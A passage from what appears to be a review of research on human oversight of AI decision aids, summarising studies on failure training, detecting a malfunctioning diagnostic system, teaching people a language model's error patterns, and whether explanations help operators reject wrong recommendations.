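Among drivers who took over control, those who had watched the responsibility video did so earlier than those who had watched the limitations video, with no detectable difference between covered and uncovered events. The responsibility group also took fewer glances of three seconds or more at the search task. Coverage did matter for anticipation, such as moving a foot towards the brake before the other car had clearly begun its manoeuvre. Compared with untrained drivers, the responsibility group had nearly five times the odds of anticipating a lane change, but no such advantage in the braking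 events. The training seems to have improved general alertness even in situations the video left out, but not the ability to foresee those particular situations.

The limitations video, the closer of the two to failure-mode training, brought no clear benefit. In the journal version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman et al. report the same overall result and also that the limitations group took over later than even the untrained drivers. In the thesis, the untrained drivers were also slower than the responsibility group, so the comparison with no training appears to depend on the analysis.

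DeGuzman found no sign that drivers were slow mainly in the braking events, as they should have been if they had treated the list of limitations as complete and relaxed whenever a situation wasn't on it. With 13 or 14 drivers in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed this effect. The braking events were also not entirely new to the drivers. All of them had done a practice drive in which a vehicle ahead braked suddenly, and once they had to intervene themselves.

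### A malfunction that most physicians did not notice

None of this helps if operators don't notice that a system has deteriorated. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers described the system as 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

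The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Because there were only two possible answers, every mistake in the last block meant that a physician had ended up agreeing with a wrong recommendation, which happened 42% of the time. Afterwards, six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether anything about the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported the decline.

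Half of the physicians had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the recommendation, a technique called cognitive forcing that researchers expect to stop people from anchoring on the system's answer. It did not help here. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The unaided answers of those who judged first did not get worse over the four blocks. From the second block on, these answers were more accurate than their final ones, because the physicians often gave up a correct answer after seeing the recommendation.

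Such a physician may have been reasoning quite well from false information. Suppose that a physician classifies a share h of sounds correctly unaided, that the system is right with probability r, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, one of them must be right, and

chance that the system is the one in error = (1 − r) × h ÷ [(1 − r) × h + r × (1 − h)]

If h is 80% (an invented figure) and the physician believes that r is 96%, this chance is only 14%, so it makes sense to defer to the system in six out of seven disagreements. If the physician knew that r had fallen to 50%, the chance would be 80%, and it would make sense for them to keep their own judgment in four out of five. Judging first helps the physician notice the disagreement, but it doesn't change what they believe about r.

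The disagreements were at first only weak evidence that the system was failing. With the same invented value of h, a physician would disagree with the system on about 2.6 sounds out of ten in the first block, 4.4 in the second and five in the third. A rise of that size in ten cases can easily be chance, and the procedure did not include telling physicians the correct answers. In the last block, they would disagree on eight sounds out of ten, which should have been hard to miss. But by then, many may have been blaming themselves for the disagreements. Their confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the system, which dropped only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

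Schlicker and colleagues tested neither failure training nor explanations. The pictures on the screen showed the heart sound, not the system's reasons. Their experiment therefore shows how physicians oversaw the system without either kind of help, but not which kind would have worked better. Physicians were told that the system was 96% accurate, which gave them no reason to consider that r could change. Failure training might have prepared them for that possibility. A more modest remedy would be to give them the correct answers for a sample of cases, since even ten would have exposed a system that was always wrong.

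### Varying the failures in a curriculum

The experiments suggest that failure training helps mainly with the failures it covers, although most of the groups were small. A message about responsibility had a broader effect in the driving simulator, but trainers can't rely on general advice to have one, since most of Bahner's students followed the wrong diagnosis despite the warning to check.

Varied practice can help people handle failures they have not practised. In one flight-simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in an aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten of them knew in advance what would fail and repeated each failure several times in a row. The other ten practised the same failures in mixed order, with different timing and wind, and knew only that something would go wrong. In the test, an engine lost power and then the rudder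 lost most of its effect on the same flight, a combination that neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had repeated known failures.

The same pilots also faced an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. Varied practice gave no detectable advantage with this fault. Practice had taught them how an aircraft behaves when its engines pull unevenly, which they needed to know for the combined failure but not for the faulty indicator. Varied practice seems to help people apply a principle to new cases without making them better at handling failures in general. The test followed soon after practice, and the faults were in an aircraft rather than a decision aid, so the size of the benefit may differ for decision aids or after a longer delay.

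Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs. For the traffic manager with the rerouting software, that would mean practising with storms the software fails to flag as well as bad routes it recommends. The trainer could mix these with correct recommendations, vary the weather and the direction of flight, and not announce which cases are faulty. After each failure, the manager would have to find a better route from the weather and congestion data, and so practise the switch that the juice-factory students rarely made. The trainer should also explain which failures have a common cause, so that the manager knows when one failure is a reason to suspect another. The manager also needs to know the software's real error rate, because failures are far more common in such a course than in normal work, and the manager may otherwise end up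 rejecting good routes.

The trainer can check whether the course transfers by leaving one kind of failure out of the practice and including it in the final test. Suppose that trained managers catch 90% of the failures they practised and 40% of the new kind, and that untrained managers also catch 40% of the new kind. In that case, the course helped only with the failures it covered. A test containing only practised failures would not have revealed this, because the trained managers would have scored 90%.

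## Can people be taught where a machine-learning system goes wrong?

In the experiments so far, somebody knew how the system failed, usually because the researchers had built the failures in. Trainers rarely know this about a machine-learning model, because no programmer wrote its rules. A computer adjusted millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fitted a large set of examples, and nobody can tell just by reading those numbers which new cases the model will get wrong. Trainers also can't assume that a model will fail at the tasks people find hard, since some models have miscounted the letters in common words but summarised vast amounts of text. Somebody therefore has to discover a model's failures before trainers can teach people about them.

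### Turning errors into lessons

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents the first complete method for teaching people where a machine-learning system goes wrong. The researchers start with cases whose correct answers are known and record how the model answers them, how people answer them alone, and when people choose to rely on the model.

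A program then converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. It searches the embeddings for groups of cases in which people either rely on the model when it is worse than they are or ignore it when it is better. A group qualifies only if it is neither tiny nor huge, the same advice about whether to rely on the model suits most of its cases, and following that advice would prevent enough mistakes.

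Next, a language model is given 15 cases from inside each group and five from outside, and writes a first description of the group. The program then looks for a case outside the group that fits the description and a case inside that doesn't, and the language model uses them to revise the description. In one example, the group consisted of pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars. After the program found a picture of a busy city street at night, the model revised the description to specify an uncongested highway.

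The researchers automated this step because people had done it badly. In their earlier study, participants had to describe the groups for themselves, and only half did so accurately. Those who did also made better decisions.

In the training, people first read a card with general facts, such as the model's average accuracy. Each lesson then presents one case from a group. The learner answers it, finds out whether they and the model were right, and sees the description of the group, more examples, and how accurate people and the model are on such cases. Learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

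Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred street picture contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model, and training raised their accuracy by 5.2%. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, with help from the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, and training had no effect.

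Participants in both tasks also saw explanations, either a box around the supposed traffic light or a sentence justifying the MMLU answer. Training helped with traffic lights even though participants saw the box, so the box had not made training redundant. The MMLU result is harder to interpret because the explanations may already have given people what the lessons offered, or the lessons may have been useless with or without explanations. Only groups without explanations could have settled this.

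### Do models fail in patterns?

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated three possible reasons for the disappointing MMLU result: the language model might not fail in teachable patterns, the method might have missed the patterns, or accuracy might be the wrong thing to measure.

They judge whether a group of cases is worth a lesson by two numbers:

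coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the system's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

The rerouting software from the earlier example is right on 65 of 70 eastbound flights and 15 of 30 westbound ones, which gives:

| Group | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 65 | 5 | 25% | 0.08 |
| Westbound | 15 | 15 | 75% | 1.00 |
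| All flights | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0.25 |

Westbound flights make a good lesson because they account for most of the software's errors and the software gets half of those flights wrong. A lesson about all flights would cover every error but would only be a general warning.

Stringham and colleagues checked whether such groups exist for language models by using questions that people had already sorted by topic. Some came from MMLU and others from MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require. They counted a topic as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three of its questions wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

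| Model | Questions | Topics worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU mathematics | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | School mathematics | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | School mathematics | 1 | 11.2% |

Teachable patterns therefore exist, but their use is limited. The one lesson about GPT-4o leaves out 89% of its errors. In MMLU mathematics, every topic passed the threshold, so the five lessons amount to a warning not to trust the model with mathematics, which is easy to remember but doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

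### Can software find the patterns?

Trainers usually don't have cases already sorted by the right topics, so Stringham and colleagues tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover the patterns without the labels. In the simplest method, they gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had answered wrongly and asked what those questions had in common. Another language model rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings were very close to a human judge's.

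The simplest method, when given only the questions, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The method from 2023 never averaged more than 3.25. The researchers found that a description scoring 4 is generally detailed enough to teach from, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important. For instance, one known weakness was multiplying and dividing fractions. A description that scored 2 named fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", so people who learned it would be suspicious of the wrong problems.

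In practice, the methods may do worse than these scores suggest. For most of them, the researchers set the number of patterns to the true number, which a trainer wouldn't know. The scores also measured only how well a method recovered the known patterns, so adding false patterns did not directly lower its score.

### Predicting an error without being able to fix it

The third possible reason is that accuracy may not show what people learned. Suppose a language model is right on half of the questions in some subject, and each question has four possible answers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject gets 25% right by guessing, so they should use the model's answers even if they know it is weak there. Their accuracy won't improve, even if the lesson worked. With the traffic lights, people had a better alternative in their own judgment. The model was right on only 62% of pictures with one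 to four traffic lights, while people working alone averaged 72% over all pictures.

Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could predict when the model would fail. Twenty participants, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said for each of 20 MMLU questions whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions that Mozannar's team had used and judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved, and the average gain was large (standardised difference 0.88, p = 0.0009). The gain averaged 20 percentage points for participants without a graduate background in computer science and 11 points for the rest.

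The researchers did not measure again how accurately participants answered with the model's help. The two measures therefore come from separate experiments with different participants, and nobody has shown that the same people learned to predict errors without answering more accurately.

The evidence that people became better at predicting real failures is weaker than the headline result. Some questions, apparently five of the 20, matched none of the descriptions, and the correct response was to recognise this. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, but nobody could have recognised the mismatch before learning the descriptions. A rise of 63 points on a quarter of the test adds 16 points to the total, which is about as much as the whole average gain. The study also had no untrained group that judged the questions twice.

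Results by subject show what went right and wrong:

| Subject | Correct predictions before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Nearly all of the subjects on which participants improved were named in the descriptions. The subjects on which they got worse were not, and participants seem to have matched those to the wrong description. According to one description, the model does well on questions related to sociology. Participants apparently applied this to moral scenarios, where they expected the model to fail on 16 questions before the training but on only three afterwards. Failure training can thus create overreliance when its descriptions are vague enough to fit cases they weren't meant for.

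The better measure depends on what operators can do with a doubtful case. If they can pass it to a specialist, they mainly need to predict the error. If they have to decide alone, a correct prediction helps little unless they have a better answer, much as students in the juice-factory experiment gained little from a warning that the displays might conflict.

### Practising on the model's explanations

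Trainers can also let people find the errors themselves. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this at Delft University of Technology with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A model recommended an answer and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. Participants answered each question alone, then again with the recommendation and highlights.

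After judging ten reviews, 177 participants practised "debugging" the model on another eight. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong, said whether the recommendation was right, and then received the correct answers. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the normal way, without feedback. Everyone then judged ten more reviews. The table gives the results for those who had practised debugging.

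| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

Underreliance rose, and overreliance did not fall. Only the drop in accuracy was statistically significant, and the last row is especially uncertain because the model was wrong on only two reviews in each set of ten. The changes in reliance did not differ detectably between participants who had practised debugging and those who hadn't, so tiredness may partly explain them. The experiment provides no evidence that debugging helps and only modest evidence that it harms.

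The training had two problems that a better course could avoid. First, the model was right on 80% of the reviews in the main task but only 50% of those in the training, and He and colleagues did not tell participants its real accuracy. Second, practice at finding a model's mistakes is a remedy for trusting it too much, and these participants already trusted it too little. They estimated that it was right on about 60% of reviews, and they would have done much better by following it every time.

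Reliance fell most clearly among participants who saw the model's mistakes at the start of the debugging phase. They switched to the model's answer in 39% of disagreements before the training and 29% afterwards. An early failure helped people in the Berlin spacecraft experiment, but they could check the gauges, whereas nothing in a hotel review proves that its author stayed at the hotel.

### Warnings that don't say where

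A general warning takes far less work than finding error patterns and teaching them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI helped with 60 samples and was wrong on the ten that had one particular mixture of cells, such as 60% dark and 40% light. The table shows how often participants misclassified these ten samples.

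| Experiment | Participants | Warning | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 198 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | 243 | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, people who were told that 80% of the recommendations were correct had an error rate of 20%, which was not reliably different from the rate in either of the other groups. The warnings seemed to do little harm, since people who received them made hardly any more mistakes when the AI was right. The third experiment repeated the second, but the warnings had almost no benefit. Of its 243 participants, 78 worked without the AI, and they misclassified only 4% of the same samples. Most of the errors in the other two groups, warned or not, therefore came from following the AI.

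Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning in the third experiment helped people once the AI was switched off. People who had been warned then misclassified 15% of the samples in question, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. They point out that the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But showing that the warning worked would require a difference between the warned and unwarned groups, and that difference was not significant.

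Participants could estimate the AI's error rate fairly well, but the warnings did not tell them where the errors occurred. In the third experiment, over 80% of participants who had used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the group given no information made the most accurate estimate but also the most errors. They did not act on the one fact that would have protected them, that the AI was always wrong on the same kind of sample. A specific lesson could have stated this in a sentence, but none of the experiments included such a lesson.

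A warning can also increase checking without improving decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly students, used a dashboard to choose the five best of ten job applicants. The dashboard misjudged three of the ten. People warned of possible errors and told to verify the ratings opened more of the detailed pages (15 instead of 8 in the first of two tasks), but they chose no more of the suitable applicants. All groups averaged over four out of five, which left little room for improvement. The warning also made people rate their decisions more highly. However, half of the rating scale was about how thoroughly they had checked, so the higher ratings may reflect effort more than confidence.

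In another experiment, a sceptical instruction did slight harm. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, or tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. They did this alone in one session and with simulated AI advice in another. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell to 45%, and then recovered. All participants read that the AI performed well but could make errors. Half also read that they should remain cautious and that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors.

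The researchers measured how much the advice improved people's sensitivity, meaning how well they sorted the pictures. Sensitivity improved by 0.85 with the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The sceptical instruction reduced the benefit of right advice by 0.13 but did not reliably reduce the harm from wrong advice.

As with the spacecraft and the camouflaged soldiers, wariness is safer when people can check the system's answer, for instance by looking at the cells. Knowing where the system fails would help even when they can't.

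### Do people learn the pattern from examples?

People might learn where a system goes wrong just by watching it work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid money to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

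Participants bid less after seeing more failures, with averages of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The chance they were bidding on is worth 45 cents with a tool that succeeds nine times in ten and 25 cents with one that succeeds half the time, so the average bid fell by only six cents when the value fell by 20. Participants had to write the instructions to the tool themselves, which may be why even those who had seen only one failure bid so little.

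Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, which is not a significant difference. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because they are more surprising. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI may be an exception, since in an unplanned analysis they bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

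Comparing bids on simple and complex diagrams within each group would show whether people learned the pattern. The average bid can't show this, because someone who had seen the tool fail on complex diagrams should have bid less for those and more for simple ones, and the two differences could cancel out. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept odd failures as long as they can see the pattern clearly, and propose telling some participants what the pattern is.

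### Lessons that expire

Even a good lesson applies only to the model the trainer tested. Stringham and colleagues found five failure patterns worth teaching in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to school mathematics problems, but only one in the newer GPT-4o's answers to the same problems. Someone who had learned the five lessons and then switched to GPT-4o would distrust it without good reason on at least four kinds of problem.

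Suppose the traffic manager has learned to ignore the rerouting software on westbound flights and picks the best route unaided 70% of the time (another invented figure). On 30 westbound flights, that gives 21 good routes, six more than the software's 15. An update then raises the software's total to 27. If nobody tells the manager about the update, they will keep ignoring the software and end up with six fewer good routes than it would have picked.

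A course on general types of failure may still apply after an update that makes a list of the system's weak topics obsolete. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations between people and language models and sorted the failures into eight types. When they replaced the original answers, which dated from around 2024, with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the mix of types seemed to stay about the same. A course like this is closer to a general warning, though, and it would still need a new figure for how often the failures occur.

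Operators are also unlikely to notice by themselves that a lesson no longer applies. In 79% of the failures in the original conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. An organisation that teaches operators about specific failures therefore has to keep its test cases, rerun them after every update, and tell operators which lessons to drop. Explanations have an advantage here because the system can generate a new one for each recommendation after an update, although operators may have to relearn how far to trust the explanations.

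## Do explanations help people catch wrong recommendations?

Explanations can make up for gaps in failure training only if operators who see them reject more of the wrong recommendations. Higher overall accuracy doesn't prove that they do, because accuracy also rises when operators accept more of the right recommendations.

### What operators see

Human-factors researchers often distinguish three levels of transparency in control displays, following a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. Each level includes the ones before it. For the rerouting software, they might look like this:

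| Level | What the display adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system proposes and what it is trying to achieve | Take route 4, to keep the delay short |
| 2 | Why it proposes this | Light traffic on route 4 outweighs its poor weather |
| 3 | The expected result and how uncertain it is | A delay of 25 minutes, or 50 if the storm moves south |

A display like this can show the numbers that the software used. But machine-learning models rarely calculate in terms that people would recognise, so designers usually generate an explanation afterwards that only approximates what the model did. The explanation may highlight the features that most influenced the output, such as words in a review or areas of a photograph. It may also show known cases that the model treats as similar to the new one, or give a written reason.

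### Accepting more right recommendations without rejecting more wrong ones

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from simulations in which people send uninhabited vehicles on missions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles on each of 200 missions. The better vehicle had the better combination of travel time, fuel use and difficulty of detection, and the importance of each varied from mission to mission. A map showed how much conditions such as rain on a vehicle's path changed these three factors. A decision aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, it had left out one of the conditions on the map or miscalculated its effect.

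For half of the missions, students saw only the weight the aid gave each criterion. For the other half, they also saw bar charts of the aid's scores, with a symbol for every condition it had taken into account and the number it had added or subtracted. Students could therefore find the aid's mistakes by comparing the charts with the map.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
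| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

The charts made students faster and more accurate, but students caught hardly any more of the aid's errors. They became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (sensitivity), but also more willing to accept any recommendation (criterion), and for wrong recommendations these changes nearly cancelled out. If the criterion had stayed at −0.25, the same gain in sensitivity would have raised the share of wrong recommendations they rejected to about 77%.

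Whether the greater readiness to accept was a mistake depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless rejection. If they are equally harmful, the best criterion for these students was about −0.5, so they moved in the right direction. If a missed error is three times as harmful, the best criterion was zero, so they moved in the wrong direction.

With the charts, students using the aid chose the better vehicle on about 86% of missions, compared with 83% in 20 practice missions without the aid. The aid alone would have been right on 75%. The students and the aid together did better than either alone, which is rare, although some of the gain over practice may have come from experience with the task. Without the charts, students did no better with the aid than they had in practice.

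Half of the students also saw a label showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its recommendation. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The labels didn't improve any overall measure, with or without the charts. With the lower label, students rejected more of the wrong recommendations (74% instead of 64%) but also accepted fewer of the right ones (87% instead of 91%). Students therefore used the labels to change their criterion from mission to mission, but their sensitivity didn't improve.

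Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft. The aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. When a low-confidence recommendation is still 60% likely to be right, accepting it is a better bet than rejecting it. The label gives operators a reason to check the recommendation more carefully, but it doesn't show them what to check.

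In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) used a similar task to test whether the benefit of transparency depends on the aid's reliability. They assigned 193 people to an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions, with medium or high transparency. Both displays showed the aid's final scores, but only the high-transparency one showed how it had calculated them. High transparency cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%. People had fewer hits with the less reliable aid when transparency was medium, but not when it was high.

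Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevents people from rejecting good advice from an unreliable aid. However, they counted a hit only if the person both accepted a right recommendation and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. The extra hits with transparency may therefore reflect better judgments of the information more than greater acceptance of good advice.

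Transparency again had no detectable effect on how many wrong recommendations people rejected. With the more reliable aid, they rejected 67% at medium transparency and 65% at high transparency. Those figures are imprecise because each person saw at most twelve wrong recommendations from that aid.

The two experiments come from the same research group and mostly tested students. Tatasciore and colleagues cite reviews that generally found people use automation better when it is transparent, across many tasks. Most of the studies they cite of experts, in settings such as nuclear control rooms and ship navigation, agree. But they also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and lowered their sensitivity.

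### Reasons that people read but could not use

In other tasks, explanations did not improve decisions. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 126 people look for the one hostile ship among six on a screen. The hostile ship either chased the participant's ship or copied its movements. An aid coloured the most suspicious ship yellow and was right 87% of the time. Half the participants also read an explanation, for example that ship 2 had copied their course on 13 of the last 15 moves.

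People found the hostile ship in 75% of trials with the aid, and the written reasons made no detectable difference to that rate. When the aid was wrong, people followed it 74% of the time with reasons and 68% without. This difference is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points lower with reasons to 20 points higher. People seem to have read the reasons, because they paused longer when one first appeared. They also trusted the aid slightly more with reasons.

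Patton and colleagues suggest that people could already recognise a ship's behaviour once the aid had pointed the ship out, and that keeping track of all the ships left them little capacity for using the aid's reasons. Another problem is that the reason only repeated the count of suspicious moves that the aid had used to pick the ship. If a harmless ship happened to move like a hostile one, the recommendation was wrong even though the reason was true. Participants would have needed the counts for the other ships to see how close the decision had been.

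A more recent experiment suggests that explanations might even do harm. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI recommendation, and about half also saw how the car's features had influenced the recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the model's input data so that it was right about only half of the cars, no better than chance.

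On average, people switched from a right answer to follow wrong advice about once across the twelve cars. The correlations that Matschak and colleagues report imply about 1.1 such switches with explanations and 0.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). Switches from a wrong answer to a right one were about equally common in both groups.

The researchers' stronger conclusion comes from questionnaires completed after the task. Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those who held these attitudes had switched to wrong advice more often. In the researchers' statistical model, these two indirect effects outweighed a direct benefit of transparency. But the researchers randomised only the explanations, not the attitudes. Participants who had followed the AI might have rated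 it as competent afterwards to justify doing so. Multiplying the steps in the model also gives a total effect of explanations on switching to wrong advice of only about 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations cause overreliance, but it gives no sign that they prevented it.

### Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that many people hardly read explanations. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI suggestion and could change their answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the most influential facts as highlights, a bar chart or a text. In one explanation shown to the bar-chart and text groups, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of those tested,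 87% missed it, although all had passed an ordinary attention check.

In every one of these cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This is sensible if the aim is to save time. But when a person and an AI make the same mistake, the explanation may be the only sign that something is wrong, and the person is unlikely to read it closely because the AI agreed with them.

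When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text explanations made switching more likely, but not always to the right answer. Among people without experience of AI, those who saw texts switched to right advice 77% of the time and to wrong advice 73% of the time, a d′ (a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong) of 0.1. For people with experience, the rates were 51% and 37%, a d′ of about 0.4. These subgroup results come from an exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation.

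### Making it cheaper to check than to redo the task

Carelessness with explanations is only one possible reason for such results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will skip both and accept the answer.

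Researchers used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations help people reject an AI's wrong suggestions. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the AI's path through the maze. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the path. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help in mazes of any size, presumably because people had to trace each step themselves. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

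The argument amounts to a simple rule. Reading an explanation is worthwhile for an operator if

cost of checking < chance that the recommendation is wrong × share of errors that the explanation exposes × cost of a missed error

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bad route adds 30 minutes of delay, the rerouting software is wrong on 20% of flights, and the traffic manager values a minute of their own time as much as a minute of delay. Accepting every route unchecked then adds an average of six minutes of delay per flight. If working out the best route by hand takes eight minutes, it isn't worthwhile. An explanation that takes two minutes to check and exposes half of the errors is worthwhile, because it saves an average of three minutes of delay per flight.

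If the software improves and is wrong on only 5% of flights, the same explanation saves 45 seconds but still takes two minutes to check. The more reliable a system is, the less reason operators have to read its explanations. Gegoff and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this in the vehicle task. With high transparency, people rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. However, this drop did not differ significantly from the change at medium transparency.

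### Giving people a reason to doubt

An explanation that is easy to check still won't help unless it looks different when the recommendation is wrong. In the maze experiments, every wrong suggestion came with a path that crossed a wall, which proved that the answer was wrong. When the researchers coloured the path blue from that wall onwards, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. But a maze is close to an ideal case. If an AI values a car at over $15,000 because of its low mileage, nothing in that explanation shows that it has given mileage too much weight.

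Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, compared three kinds of explanation in an experiment where 501 people used AI advice to pick mushrooms, a task in which a wrong decision can be fatal. Some participants saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI, others saw similar examples, and others saw visual concepts the AI had detected. Similar examples improved decisions most, but the effects varied by mushroom. All three kinds seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one.

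Similar examples may have an advantage over heat maps because people can compare them with the mushroom in front of them and see, for instance, that the gills look different. A heat map over the cap shows that the cap influenced the AI's answer, but that answer could still be wrong.

An older study, *HIVE* (2021), tested more directly whether explanations for right and wrong answers look different. People saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one. When the model had classified a bird photograph correctly, they succeeded 34% to 71% of the time, depending on the kind of explanation. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time. Evidently, the explanation for a wrong answer often looked as convincing as the one for the right answer.

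How much the explanations for right and wrong recommendations need to differ depends on the threshold for rejecting a recommendation. For the rerouting software, that threshold was 4 when both kinds of mistake do equal harm, so an explanation would have to be four times as likely to come with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. Suppose that 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones come with an odd-looking explanation. Such an explanation is only three times as likely with a wrong recommendation, so it's a good reason to investigate further but not to reject the route.

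The charts in the vehicle task were much more informative than this. All of the wrong recommendations came with a mistake in the aid's calculations, compared with 10% of the right ones. Someone who rejected every recommendation that contained a mistake would have caught all of the aid's wrong recommendations and been right on about 92% of missions. Students rejected only 73% of the wrong recommendations, so they often missed the mistakes or did not act on them. Finding a mistake took more work than in the maze, because students had to compare symbols and numbers on the chart with those on the map. The charts also made it quicker to agree with the aid, since they marked the better vehicle on each criterion in green.

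### When the explanation does not match the model

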